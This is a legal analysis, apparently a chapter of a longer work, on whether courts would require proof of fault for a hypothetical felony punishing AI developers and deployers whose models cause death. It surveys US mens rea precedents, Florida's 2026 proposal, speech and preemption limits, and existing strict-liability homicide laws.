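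In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), juries had convicted two doctors of unlawfully prescribing opioids and other controlled drugs, and each received a sentence of more than twenty years. The statute made it a crime, "except as authorized", to dispense such drugs "knowingly or intentionally". The doctors plainly knew that they were writing prescriptions, but the Court held that they also had to know that the prescriptions were unauthorized, meaning that they served no legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of practice. Prescribing is ordinarily lawful and useful, the regulation describing authorized prescriptions was vague, and the penalties were severe. As in *Gypsum*, the Court wanted to avoid deterring lawful conduct that was close to what the statute prohibited.

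*Ruan* makes *Balint* less useful to a prosecutor than it first seems. Both cases involved dangerous, tightly regulated drugs, but in *Ruan* the Court still required fault where the defendants were doctors, whose profession the public needs, and the boundary of lawful conduct was unclear. However, the statute in *Ruan* already contained the word "knowingly", which helped the doctors.

### The sample offence as an old crime or a new one

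The state could argue that the sample offence is new, because no common-law court convicted anyone of releasing software, and quote Jackson's remark that silence about fault may mean something different in a new offence than in an old one. The company could reply that only the reference to AI is new. Courts punished killing and wounding long before public welfare offences existed, and they ordinarily required fault. Jackson described offences that mostly punish danger, whereas the sample offence requires a death or serious injury.

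The company has the stronger argument here, but the point matters less than it did in 1952, because the Court has since applied the presumption to offenses involving food stamps, price-fixing and gun registration, none of which came from the common law.

The amount of innocent conduct that a strict reading would catch matters more. In *Liparota v. United States* (1985), the Court required knowledge for the unauthorized possession of food stamps, largely because a strict reading would have criminalized apparently innocent conduct. The sample offence covers every deployer, including a small recipe website whose chatbot suggests replacing butter with a nut spread. If a reader with an allergy dies, the website's owner is a felon on a literal reading, even if she had instructed the chatbot to warn about allergens and checked that it did. The state would answer that very few deployers will ever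 cause a death, but the majority in *Staples* was concerned with the state of mind of the people a statute could catch, and this owner's is about as innocent as any defendant's could be.

### Whether a general-purpose model is more like a grenade or a gun

The state would argue that a general-purpose model is closer to a grenade than to the rifle in Staples, starting with the differences between the defendants. Staples was a private owner with a rifle at home, while a developer is a business that sells a powerful product to the public. The developer knows that its models make mistakes because it tests the models and warns users about the mistakes, so it should expect legislators to want to regulate the product. Developers also lack the tradition that protected gun owners, since companies have sold general-purpose models for only a few years. And a patient who receives a dose from a medication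 tool is at least as helpless as the buyers whom Taft thought Congress wanted to protect.

The company would start from the majority's statement that a dangerous thing may also be "entirely innocent". Most people who use a general-purpose model want a letter written or some code corrected. Makers design guns to be capable of injuring people, so the company would argue that if owning a gun is innocent, offering a writing assistant surely is too. It could also compare the model to the rifle in the case. According to the majority, owners can convert virtually any semi-automatic into a machine gun, wear alone can sometimes do it, and the gun may show no outward sign of the change. A downstream firm can likewise retrain or reconfigure a model so that it behaves in ways its developer never saw.

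The company's best argument is that even a careful deployer in the dosing case could not have discovered at launch that the patient would die. By contrast, the seller in *Balint* could have had his stock analysed, and Staples could have learned what his rifle was by firing it. A rule that people must discover the facts at their peril makes some sense in cases like those, where the facts were discoverable. The state could reply that the deployer should then have stayed out of medicine. That may be a good reason for a legislature to impose strict liability, but it gives a court little reason to assume that the legislature has already done so.

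Much would depend on how the court described the product. Thomas insisted that judges, not juries, must identify the class of dangerous things that puts people on notice of strict regulation, and he took that class to be guns in general. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought it should be semi-automatics readily convertible into machine guns, and he would have upheld the conviction. If the class is "general-purpose AI models", most of the models in it do nothing alarming, so guns are the closer comparison. If it is "software that sets doses of dangerous drugs", the deployer is working in a field where everyone expects strict rules.

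The sample offence refers to general-purpose models, so a court should start with the broader class and require fault. The *Balint* argument would apply more strongly to a statute limited to medication software. Even then, it would be stronger against the deployer, which chose to enter medicine, than against a developer that supplied the same model to everybody.

### Why the gravity of the injury works in both directions

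The risk of deaths strengthens the state's argument that the legislature meant to put public safety ahead of the industry's interests. But legislatures usually punish graver harms more heavily, and courts treat a heavy penalty as evidence that the legislature expected prosecutors to prove fault.

According to the majority in *Staples*, the public welfare offences that courts first recognized nearly always carried only fines or short jail terms. One early Massachusetts statute, for example, allowed a fine of up to $200, six months in jail, or both. Thomas suggested that punishing such an offence as a felony might be "simply incompatible" with the theory behind it. On that view, courts would read every felony statute as requiring mens rea unless Congress had clearly said otherwise. The majority did not adopt that rule. It held only that a severe penalty is a further reason to require mens rea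 where, without that requirement, the defendant would need to know only about traditionally lawful conduct.

Some precedents support strict liability even for serious offences. Stevens, dissenting in *Staples*, pointed out that the offence in *Balint* carried five years, and the majority itself cited *State v. Lindberg*, a 1923 Washington decision that applied the public welfare doctrine to a felony. Oregon's school-zone decision, *State v. Rutley*, even treated the heavy penalty as a reason for strict liability. Still, the sample offence combines a felony label with ordinarily lawful conduct, the combination that persuaded the *Staples* majority to require proof of fault.

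A legislature that relies on silence is therefore more likely to get strict liability if it keeps the penalty low. If it kept the words of the sample offence but replaced the felony with a $5,000 fine, the company would lose one of its better arguments for requiring fault, even though the patient had still died. The sanction matters more than the injury under both the presumption and the MPC, but judges applying the presumption treat it as evidence of what the legislature intended, while the MPC sets a fixed limit.

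### Three wordings of the sample offence

As worded, the sample offence is silent about fault. A federal court would probably require fault about the risk of death or serious injury, but how much is less clear. *Gypsum* suggests it would require knowledge that such harm was probable, while a state with the MPC's default rule would require recklessness. The careful deployer would be acquitted under either standard. The product lead who knew the model sometimes confused units, but shipped the tool anyway, could be convicted under the recklessness standard but perhaps not under *Gypsum*, since a known risk is not always probable.

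Now suppose the legislature adds a fault word:

> "A developer or deployer who knowingly deploys a general-purpose AI model that causes death or serious bodily injury commits a felony of the third degree."

Prosecutors would argue that the legislature considered fault and required it for the deployment but not for the injury. The defence would cite *X-Citement Video* and argue that "knowingly" should extend to the injury, because deploying a model is lawful and the injury is what makes the conduct criminal. That case is hard to apply here because the performer's age is already a fact when someone ships the film. A patient's death has not happened when the deployer switches on the tool, so the deployer can know only how likely an injury is.

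A federal court might therefore require knowledge that the model was likely to injure someone seriously, or it might apply "knowingly" only to the deployment and apply the presumption separately to the injury. Either reading would require some fault about the danger, so the careful deployer would probably be acquitted. Texas courts might not adopt either reading, because the word "knowingly" could displace the state's default rule.

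The last version leaves much less room for interpretation:

> "A developer or deployer whose general-purpose AI model causes death or serious bodily injury commits a felony of the third degree, without regard to culpable mental state."

A court would very probably apply this as written. Thomas wrote in *Staples* that Congress "remains free" to remove a mens rea requirement explicitly. The words would also make a purpose to impose absolute liability "plainly appear" under section 2.05 of the MPC. They even seem to remove the minimum requirement that courts have kept for public welfare offences, that the defendant know it is dealing with something dangerous. The only limits left would be the MPC's rule on grading, where a state has it, and the Constitution.

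### Florida's proposal of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that the proposal could cover any business that owns, controls or distributes an AI system, including one with practical control over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable* adds that control includes making the system available to users in Florida. The proposal would therefore reach both developers and deployers. Uthmeier said it might also extend to social media companies that use the technology, according to FOX 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026).

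The penalties would be fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and possibly suspension of the company's activity in the state, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. The proposal is narrower than the sample offence in one respect, because the chatbot must have participated in a crime, and an accidental overdose would not ordinarily qualify. But Uthmeier also wants to hold chatbots liable for medical advice, which he describes as the unlicensed practice of medicine. If a tool's output counted as that crime, the proposal might cover the dosing case.

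The Capitolist reports that Uthmeier's office did not release full statutory language or specify what knowledge, intent or involvement prosecutors would have to prove. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* reports that nobody had drafted the legislation yet. The legislature will not consider it until March 2027 unless the governor calls a special session. Uthmeier has asked how aware OpenAI's executives were of the crimes and what they intended, but those questions concern his investigation under existing law and do not show that the new offence would require awareness or intent.

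The choice of verb could matter a great deal. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* quotes Uthmeier as wanting to punish companies whose products "aid or abet" crimes, and notes that it is unclear how prosecutors would determine that a platform had "participated" in one. Jackson wrote in *Morissette* that a legislature that borrows an established legal term presumably knows the meaning courts have given it. A court could therefore read "aid or abet" to require the intention that accomplice liability ordinarily requires, though the company would argue about its own intention and the state about the chatbot's output. A court would have more freedom to interpret "participate" because the term has less legal history.

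Florida's legislators have specified fault in other AI measures. In 2025 they made it a felony to "willfully and knowingly" create, solicit or possess AI-generated pornographic images of a person without consent, according to Axios' *Inside Florida's push to regulate AI* (2026). The Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482*, a bill on companion chatbots, included liability for "knowing or reckless" violations. If the new bill were silent on fault, prosecutors could argue that the legislature knows how to require it and chose not to.

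Florida's courts have not been receptive to that kind of argument. In *Chicone v. State* (1996), the Florida Supreme Court read a drug possession statute to require that the defendant know the substance was illicit. In *State v. Giorgetti* (2004), it read a knowledge requirement into statutes that made it a felony for a sexual offender to fail to report a change of address. A Florida court would probably do the same with a chatbot statute that is silent about fault. The absence of a prison term would help the state, but a conviction for taking part in a murder and a ban on doing business in Florida are not petty penalties for a company.

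If Uthmeier wants to convict companies whose executives knew nothing, the legislature will probably have to state in the bill that knowledge is not required. It did something similar in 2002, when it overrode *Chicone* with a statute declaring that knowledge of a drug's illicit nature is not an element of the state's drug offences, but that defendants may raise lack of that knowledge as an affirmative defence. A chatbot bill could likewise leave it to the company to show that it did not know.

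## Whether the Constitution forbids serious punishment without fault

If the legislature enacted the sample offence with the words "without regard to culpable mental state" and added that section 2.05 does not reduce its grade, the careful deployer in the dosing case would have only constitutional arguments left. It would first argue that a conviction denies it due process of law, which the Fifth Amendment requires of the federal government and the Fourteenth requires of the states.

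The general rule is against a deployer who argues that the Constitution forbids serious punishment without fault. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Shevlin-Carpenter Co. v. Minnesota* (1910), a lumber company had cut about 2.4 million feet of timber on state land after its permit ran out. Minnesota's highest court found that the company honestly and reasonably believed it still had permission. The statute made it pay double the timber's value anyway, and also provided for fines and imprisonment. The Supreme Court upheld the statute. Justice McKenna wrote that a legislature may provide that people do certain acts at their peril, with no defence of good faith or ignorance. The case concerned only a money judgment of $14,664.12, but later courts have relied on that statement in cases where defendants faced prison.

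### The exception for passive conduct

According to a count quoted in the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch State of Washington v. Blake*, the U.S. Supreme Court has struck down a strict liability crime only once outside speech cases. That case was *Lambert v. California* (1957). Los Angeles required anyone with a felony conviction to register with the police after five days in the city. Virginia Lambert, who had a forgery conviction and had lived there for more than seven years, had never registered. The trial court refused to hear evidence that she did not know of the duty, fined her $250 and put her on probation for three years.

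Justice Douglas, writing for the majority, accepted that lawmakers have "wide latitude" to leave knowledge and diligence out of an offence. But Lambert's conduct was "wholly passive", and nothing about living in a city would prompt a person to ask whether she had to register. The city therefore had to show that she knew of the duty or probably knew. Justice Frankfurter, dissenting, saw no difference in fairness between punishing Lambert and imprisoning a drug seller for five years when he did not know he had done wrong. His prediction that the decision would become "a derelict on the waters of the law" has so far proved mostly right.

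*Lambert* would help few AI companies. The defendant in that case did not know the law, whereas a careful deployer can read the statute and is ignorant only of a fact, that a particular output would be wrong. *Lambert* also concerned a failure to act, but switching on a medication tool is an act, and Justice Douglas distinguished laws that regulate business activities. The decision fits better if the charge is that the deployer left a faulty tool in service. Even then, Douglas excluded failures to act in circumstances that should alert a person to the consequences, and complaints about wrong doses would surely alert the deployer.

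### The split over felonies without fault

Two federal courts of appeals disagreed in the 1980s about whether the Constitution allows a felony conviction without proof of fault. Both cases concerned the Migratory Bird Treaty Act, which made selling a protected bird a felony punishable by up to two years in prison and a $2,000 fine. The Act did not mention fault, and both courts declined to read a fault requirement into it.

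In *United States v. Wulff* (1985), the defendant had sold an undercover agent a necklace of hawk and owl talons. The indictment accused him of acting "knowingly", and he asked the trial court to strike the word so that he could attack the statute for not requiring knowledge. His challenge succeeded. The Sixth Circuit held that Congress may omit fault only where the penalty is relatively small and the conviction does not "gravely besmirch" the defendant. The possible two-year sentence was not small, and a felon lost several rights, including the rights to sit on a jury and to possess a gun.

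One weakness of the test is that the court extrapolated it from *Holdridge v. United States*, a 1960 decision Harry Blackmun wrote before he joined the Supreme Court. Blackmun listed circumstances in which a strict liability offence is constitutional, including small penalties, but he did not write that an offence without them is always unconstitutional.

A year later the Third Circuit (1986), in *United States v. Engler*, reinstated the conviction of a man who had sold hawk claws and other bird parts to undercover agents. The government had conceded that the Constitution required fault for this felony, but the majority held that it did not. It thought the differences between six months and two years in prison, and between fines of $500 and $2,000, were too slight to decide a constitutional question. It also listed strict liability offences that the Supreme Court had upheld with longer maximum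 terms, including five years for the drug sales in *Balint* and ten for the unregistered grenades in *Freed*. The majority treated the conduct as decisive, because selling protected birds is active conduct and a seller would hardly be surprised to learn that it is not innocent.

Judge Higginbotham agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He would have read a fault requirement into the statute, and he thought the majority had paid too little attention to how being labeled a felon affects a person looking for work. Congress added the word "knowingly" to the felony provision later in 1986, so the Supreme Court never had to settle the disagreement.

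As applied to an individual, the sample offence would fail the Sixth Circuit's test, since a third-degree felony carries up to five years in prison. It would not automatically pass the Third Circuit's test either. Someone who sells hawk claws or hand grenades expects legal regulation, but someone who adds a writing assistant to a website may not. A company selling medication software would find it much harder to claim that it didn't expect regulation.

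A third bird case is closer to an AI accident, because nobody was trying to harm or sell birds. In *United States v. Apollo Energies* (2010), the Tenth Circuit considered two oil operators whose equipment had trapped and killed birds. The offences were misdemeanours. Apollo was fined $1,500, and the other operator, Walker, was fined $250 for each of two violations. The court held that the offence imposed strict liability and that due process generally allowed this, but it reversed one of Walker's convictions because he had no reason at the time to know that the equipment endangered birds.

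On that reasoning, the careful deployer has a defence if nobody could have foreseen the injury. The prosecution would answer that everyone knows models make mistakes, and only the phrasing that produced this one was unforeseen. A court would uphold the conviction if it described the risk as "wrong doses", but might not if it described the risk as "a wrong dose despite these checks". The defence would also weaken with every reported injury.

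### Minnesota and Washington

State courts can give defendants more protection than the federal Constitution does. In *State v. Guminga* (1986), a Minnesota Supreme Court case, investigators took a 17-year-old woman to a restaurant, where a waitress served her alcohol. Prosecutors charged the owner, George Guminga, under a statute that made him liable for the waitress's sale. They did not argue that he knew about the sale. He faced up to a year in jail, a fine of up to $3,000, or both.

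The court struck down the statute under Minnesota's constitution alone. It held that the state may not convict a person of a crime punishable by imprisonment for an act he did not commit, know of or consent to. It reasoned that civil fines or the loss of a liquor licence could protect minors without making the owner a criminal. The dissent replied that owners would treat fines as an ordinary business expense, which is also the usual worry about fining large AI companies.

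The majority quoted the MPC's commentary on strict liability at length and gave part of the MPC's limit constitutional force, so Minnesota's legislature cannot override that part by writing a clearer statute. But the decision concerns liability for someone else's act, so an executive who only held office when a colleague launched the medication tool could rely on it, though the colleague probably could not.

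In *State v. Blake* (2021), the Washington Supreme Court struck down the state's drug possession statute under both the state and federal constitutions. The statute made possession a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and did not require prosecutors to prove knowledge. Shannon Blake had a small bag of methamphetamine in the coin pocket of her jeans. She testified that a friend had bought the jeans second-hand and given them to her two days before her arrest, and that she did not know about the drugs. The court relied on *Lambert* and gave the example of a postal worker who unknowingly delivers a parcel of drugs.

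The penalty in *Blake* was the same number of years as in the sample offence, but the court objected to imposing so heavy a penalty on "innocent and passive" conduct, not to the penalty alone. It reaffirmed that a legislature may use strict liability to protect the public from the dangers of modern life by placing the burden on those best able to prevent them. A prosecutor would say that an AI developer fits this description exactly. According to the Federalist Society, Justice Stephens, who wrote separately, thought the majority had confused the mental element of a crime with the act. If she is right, later courts may struggle to decide which conduct counts as passive.

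### When the injury comes through words

A chatbot that gives a user bad medical advice causes harm through text, and the First Amendment restricts strict liability for text more than due process restricts it in cases about birds or drugs. *Smith v. California* (1959) concerned a Los Angeles ordinance that made it a crime for a bookseller to stock an obscene book, whether or not he knew what was in it. The Supreme Court held the ordinance unconstitutional, even though the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. It reasoned that a bookseller who might be convicted over any book on his shelves would sell only books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books he had not inspected. The Court contrasted booksellers with food sellers, whom a state may hold strictly liable for what they sell.

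*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) applied similar reasoning to a speaker. Billy Counterman had sent a musician hundreds of Facebook messages, some of them frightening, and the state courts asked only whether a reasonable person would find them threatening. The Supreme Court held that the prosecution must prove he was at least reckless, meaning that he was aware others could regard the messages as threatening and sent them anyway. The First Amendment does not protect true threats either, but the Court wanted a margin of safety so that people would not keep lawful opinions to themselves for fear of misjudging what the law allows.

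The argument from *Smith* applies easily to chatbots because no deployer can read every answer before users do. A company that risks a felony conviction for any fatal answer could protect itself by making its chatbot refuse all medical questions, including the many it would have answered correctly. *Smith* and *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) do not necessarily require proof of recklessness when the harm comes from medical advice. The Court in *Smith* declined to say what mental state would be enough, and *Gertz* lets states hold publishers civilly liable for negligently defaming private individuals. But *Gertz* does not allow even civil liability without fault.

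The state could reply that the sample offence, which applies equally to a model that steers a car, punishes causing death and not expressing opinions. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), however, the Supreme Court closely scrutinized a law aimed generally at conduct because communication triggered it in that case. The deployer therefore has a weak speech argument if a medication tool sets a pump directly, and a much better one if a general chatbot discusses treatment with a patient. A tool that displays a dose to a nurse falls somewhere in between, because a court might treat the number as information or as a working part of a medical product.

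All this assumes that model output counts as speech, which no appeals court has decided. The leading ruling came on 21 May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a teenage boy who killed himself after exchanges with a chatbot. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that the defendants compared the chatbot's characters to computer-controlled characters in video games, which courts protect as speech. The mother's lawyers cited a 1980s case about a talking cat, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

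Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in central Florida, wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". But she let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", WUFT (2025) reports. The ruling was less final than law firm headlines suggested. As *The Listener's First Amendment*, an article on liability for chatbots, points out, Conway tied her refusal to the early stage of the case, and the parties settled in January 2026 before any appeal court could rule. FIRE, a free speech organisation, had filed a brief arguing that she failed to see what her decision meant for speech.

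Other cases have not settled the question. On 24 July 2026 Google failed to get the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over false statements by its AI dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Defamation law already requires fault, so the ruling lends little support to liability without fault. In a civil suit over the Florida State University shooting, a widow has argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* described that case as in its early stages and found no definitive guidance from any court.

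A court may not need to decide whether a model can be a speaker. On a September 2026 panel (transcript in NetCaucus, 2026), Corbin Barthold of the trade group NetChoice emphasized the rights of listeners, arguing that people today have a right to read Aristotle even though Aristotle has no First Amendment rights. He added that developers also make expressive choices, such as how firmly a model disagrees with its user. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center agreed that some of what developers do is expressive but thought that much of it is not. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that users clearly have speech interests at stake but that the First Amendment has never been absolute.

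The listener argument seems likely to succeed for general chatbots, because it depends on what users lose, not on what a model is. If it succeeds, *Smith* would probably bar strict criminal liability for the text chatbots produce. Calling the offence a violation would not necessarily make it constitutional, because a large enough fine, like a prison term, could make a company withdraw lawful answers.

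### How large a fine the Constitution allows

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, and *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) confirmed that this binds the states. A fine is excessive if it is grossly disproportionate to the gravity of the offence. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The Supreme Court refused to let the government take all of it, partly because the money was lawful and his failure to report it had done little harm.

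Those two considerations conflict in the dosing case. A careful deployer is less culpable than Bajakajian, who knew he had to report the money, but a patient has died. Courts also defer to the legislature's view of how serious an offence is. A fine of $50 million for each death might survive against a large developer, especially if the statute let the judge reduce it, and a fine of double the deployer's gain would be more likely to survive. A $50 million fine would look plainly excessive against the recipe website whose chatbot suggested a nut spread. The Court in *Bajakajian* did not decide whether a defendant's wealth matters. It also has not decided whether the clause protects companies, though Colorado's highest court held in 2019 that it does.

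### Federal law as an obstacle to a state offence

A conflicting federal law overrides a state offence even if the offence is constitutional. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that "another information content provider" supplied. It exempts federal criminal law but not state criminal law, so it would not block the sample offence if Congress enacted it, but might if Florida did.

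The protection is strong for a website that hosts a user's post. It is doubtful for a model's own answer, because the statute treats anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information as its provider. A developer whose model composed a fatal answer would struggle to argue that someone else created it. The argument would be stronger if the model only reproduced a web page. A deployer could also argue that the developer provided the answer, but a deployer that wrote the tool's instructions and chose its sources probably helped create the answer too. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these questions.

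Congress could also displace state AI laws directly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he asked for a bill to preempt many of them. The order cannot invalidate a state statute by itself. The task force would have to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution, for instance by burdening interstate commerce too heavily.

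Congress does not appear to have passed a general preemption law by December 2026. In late September, the moderator of the NetCaucus panel still described policymakers as beginning to formulate a response to AI risks. If Congress does pass one with the typical exception for laws that apply to everyone, such as those on manslaughter, the sample offence would be among the first state crimes preempted, because it applies only to AI models.

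### Canada's rule on prison

Canadian courts divide the offences that American lawyers usually call strict liability into two kinds. Due care is a defence to a "strict liability" offence if the defendant proves it, but it is no defence to an "absolute liability" offence. In *Re B.C. Motor Vehicle Act* (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a British Columbia law that imposed at least seven days in jail for driving without a valid licence or while prohibited from driving, even if the driver did not know of the prohibition or suspension. The court held that combining absolute liability with imprisonment violates section 7 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects liberty against laws that breach "the principles of fundamental justice".

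Canada's Charter forbids any possibility of jail for an offence that gives the accused no chance to show due care. An engineer therefore could not go to prison under the sample offence if the statute left her no such defence, and a judge would not have to decide whether five years is a "relatively small" penalty. The rule protects a person's liberty, so it gives much less help to a company facing only a fine. Like section 2.05 of the MPC, it depends on the sanction and not on how badly anybody was hurt. A legislature can override it too, but only by declaring expressly that the law applies despite the Charter, and that declaration lapses after five years unless renewed.

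### Which versions of the sample offence would probably survive

A version of the offence punishable only by a fine would very probably satisfy due process. Even the Sixth Circuit accepted strict liability with small penalties, and Minnesota's court recommended civil penalties. The remaining constitutional risks are a fine far out of proportion to the offence and, for chatbots, a First Amendment challenge.

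A felony that applies only to companies would probably survive too, though less certainly. A company cannot go to prison, so the decisions about jail are much less relevant. The label "felon", which counted heavily in *Wulff*, can still harm a company, and it may lose public contracts if convicted. But judges have tended to worry about what the label does to people, such as taking away their right to sit on a jury. The speech and preemption objections would be the same as for the first version.

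Courts are most likely to strike down the offence if it allows prison for individuals. The Supreme Court has never forbidden prison without fault, and prosecutors could cite *Balint*, *Engler* and New Jersey's law on drug deaths. But the sample offence's five-year maximum would fail the test in *Wulff*, and Minnesota's constitution would protect an executive who took no part in the launch. Elsewhere, the outcome would depend largely on the defendant. A court might well uphold a short sentence for someone who chose to sell medication software and had read reports of similar tools getting doses wrong. It would be much less likely to uphold one for the owner of the recipe website, whose chatbot left out a warning.

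## Existing crimes that punish a death without proof of fault about the death

Several American crimes now in force impose strict liability for a death, although people often say that strict liability is confined to minor matters such as speeding and mislabelled food. In New Jersey, a person who gives a friend heroin can go to prison for twenty years if the friend dies of it, even if nobody could have foreseen the death. A drunk driver who kills someone in Texas faces up to twenty years, also without proof of fault about the death, and nearly every state has some version of felony murder. A legislator defending the sample offence would cite these laws, but how strongly they support it depends on what the defendants had already done wrong before anyone died.

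### New Jersey's drug-death offence

Section 2C:35-9 of New Jersey's criminal code applies to anyone who unlawfully makes, distributes or dispenses methamphetamine, LSD, PCP or any other drug in the two most tightly controlled schedules, which include heroin and cocaine. It makes that person "strictly liable" for a death that results from taking the drug. This is a first-degree crime, with a sentence of ten to twenty years. If nobody dies, the same conduct is a second-degree crime with a maximum of ten years or a third-degree crime with a maximum of five.

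New Jersey Courts' *Strict Liability for Drug Induced Deaths* (1997), a model jury instruction, divides the offence into four elements: the defendant supplied the drug, the defendant did so knowingly or purposely, the victim took it, and the victim died as a result. The requirement of knowledge or purpose applies only to supplying the drug. For the death, the prosecution must prove causation, under a special rule that excludes deaths too remote to blame on the defendant.

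The leading decision is the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State of New Jersey v. Lucy Maldonado* (1994). Maldonado obtained heroin for her boyfriend, Larry Dunka, as a favour, without profit. He injected it, and his brother found him dead the next morning. She pleaded guilty while keeping her right to challenge the statute, and was sentenced to fifteen years in prison, with no parole for the first seven. The court heard her appeal together with that of Carlos Rodriguez, who had supplied cocaine to Fred Bennett. When police broke in, Bennett swallowed a bag of it to hide the evidence. He then watched medical workers try to revive a woman who had done the same, told them he had swallowed nothing, and died about half an hour later. Rodriguez was sentenced to eighteen years for the death.

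Both defendants argued that a legislature has less power to dispense with fault as the punishment becomes more severe, much as the Sixth Circuit had held in *Wulff*. The court disagreed, reading *Lambert* as protecting only people whose conduct is so passive and blameless that they have no notice that they are breaking the law, which does not describe drug dealers. It even wrote that states need less justification for strict liability in serious crimes than in regulatory offences.

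The court's main examples of serious crimes were felony murder and selling drugs near schools, where the defendant was already committing a felony. That may explain the ranking, which otherwise seems backwards. The court reasoned similarly about drug deaths, saying that dealers can fairly "be held to the knowledge" that their drugs may kill, and that whatever moral culpability the offence needed was "inextricably embedded" in it. Defence counsel guessed that far fewer than one drug deal in a thousand ends in a death. The court thought such figures almost irrelevant, because drugs did kill many people and dealing seriously threatened society even apart from those deaths. A state prosecuting an AI company could cite the decision to show that a harm need not be frequent, but it could hardly claim that offering a writing assistant threatens society whether or not anyone dies.

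New Jersey's default fault rule did not protect Maldonado, because the legislature can override it with a clear indication, and the words "strictly liable" are such an indication. The MPC's downgrade to a violation would not have helped her either, because her offence was in the criminal code.

The offence was still a first-degree crime in May 2026 (New Jersey Statutes, *Strict Liability for Drug-Induced Deaths*). Offenders probably serve longer than they once did. The court in *Maldonado* assumed that they would usually be paroled after three years of a fifteen-year term, but in *State of New Jersey v. Kathleen Cullum* (2001), an appeal court applied the state's No Early Release Act, which requires offenders to serve 85 per cent of their sentence. A bill from January 2026 would impose life imprisonment if the victim was under eighteen (Legiplex, *New Jersey Assembly Bill A219*, 2026).

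In 1994 the court counted at least thirteen other jurisdictions with similar laws. New York has no such law, as the court noted in *State v. Noel E. Ferguson* (2019).

### Drunk driving in Texas and New Jersey

In Texas, a person who drives in a public place while intoxicated and, "by reason of that intoxication", causes a death "by accident or mistake" commits intoxication manslaughter under section 49.08 of the Penal Code's *Intoxication and Alcoholic Beverage Offenses*. Section 49.11, *Proof of Mental State Unnecessary* (2023), provides that "proof of a culpable mental state is not required". The offence is a second-degree felony, punishable by two to twenty years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000, according to the Thiessen Law Firm, which defends such cases. If the victim survives with serious bodily injury, the crime is intoxication assault, a third-degree felony like the sample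 offence.

In 2025, Texas raised the penalties for impaired drivers who kill. Killing more than one person in the same incident is now a first-degree felony, punishable by five to 99 years or life in prison (Abbott, 2025, *New enhanced penalties in impaired driving cases*). The Texas Legislature's *Grayson's Law* also made the offense a first-degree felony for drivers who had an earlier intoxication conviction and were in the state in violation of its illegal-entry law.

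Although the driver's mental state is irrelevant, the prosecution must prove that the drinking caused the crash. Hix (2025), a Texas prosecutor advising other prosecutors in *How to charge roadway fatalities involving intoxication*, calls this the most significant challenge of the charge. He recalls a very drunk driver who killed a cyclist in the middle of a curving road, in the rain, in the middle of the night. A sober driver might have hit the cyclist too, so the charge would have been very hard to prove. The drinking must also be voluntary, according to a Texas appeal court in *Brown v. State* (2009), so someone whose drink a stranger spiked should not be guilty.

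New Jersey has had its own offence of strict liability vehicular homicide since 2017. It is a third-degree crime with a sentence of three to five years. The New Jersey Legislature's *Upgrades strict liability vehicular homicide to crime of second degree* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would raise that to five to ten years. The test in New Jersey is whether the victim would have died without the defendant's driving, whereas in Texas it is whether the victim would have died without the defendant's intoxication. The driver who hit the cyclist would be easier to convict in New Jersey, though a jury could still find the death too remote.

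An older New Jersey case required even less connection between the unlawful act and the injury. In *State v. Fearick* (1976), which the New Jersey Supreme Court cited in *Maldonado*, a driver with a suspended licence faced mandatory imprisonment because he had been in an accident that injured someone, even though the accident was not his fault. His unlawful act was driving while suspended, which had nothing to do with why the cars collided.

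### Felony murder and the Code's presumption

The classic felony murder rule makes a person guilty of murder if someone dies because of a felony that the person is committing or attempting. In a standard example, a bank robber is guilty of murder when a teller presses the alarm and dies of an electric shock from faulty wiring. New Jersey's courts treat felony murder as an absolute liability offence. At the time of *Maldonado*, the offence carried thirty years without parole.

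Texas prosecutors can base a felony murder charge on felony drunk driving, without proving a mental state for either offence. In the Texas Tenth Court of Appeals' *Robert Blake Adams v. State* (2011), a driver with more than four times the legal blood alcohol limit crossed the centre line and killed another motorist. His two earlier convictions for drunk driving made this offence a felony. The state also had to prove an act "clearly dangerous to human life", and crossing into oncoming traffic was enough. He was sentenced to sixty-five years in prison. The court rejected his due process challenge, noting that the Supreme Court has never adopted a general constitutional doctrine of mens rea. Most people would blame Adams, but the prosecution did not have to prove any of the MPC's four kinds of fault.

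Law360's *When Murder Charges Reach People Who Didn't Kill* reports that felony murder exists in forty-eight states, all except Hawaii and Kentucky. That count overstates the rule's reach because it includes Michigan, whose highest court has required separate proof of malice since 1980. England abolished the rule by statute in 1957, and France and Germany never had it, according to *Murder*, a chapter of an American treatise.

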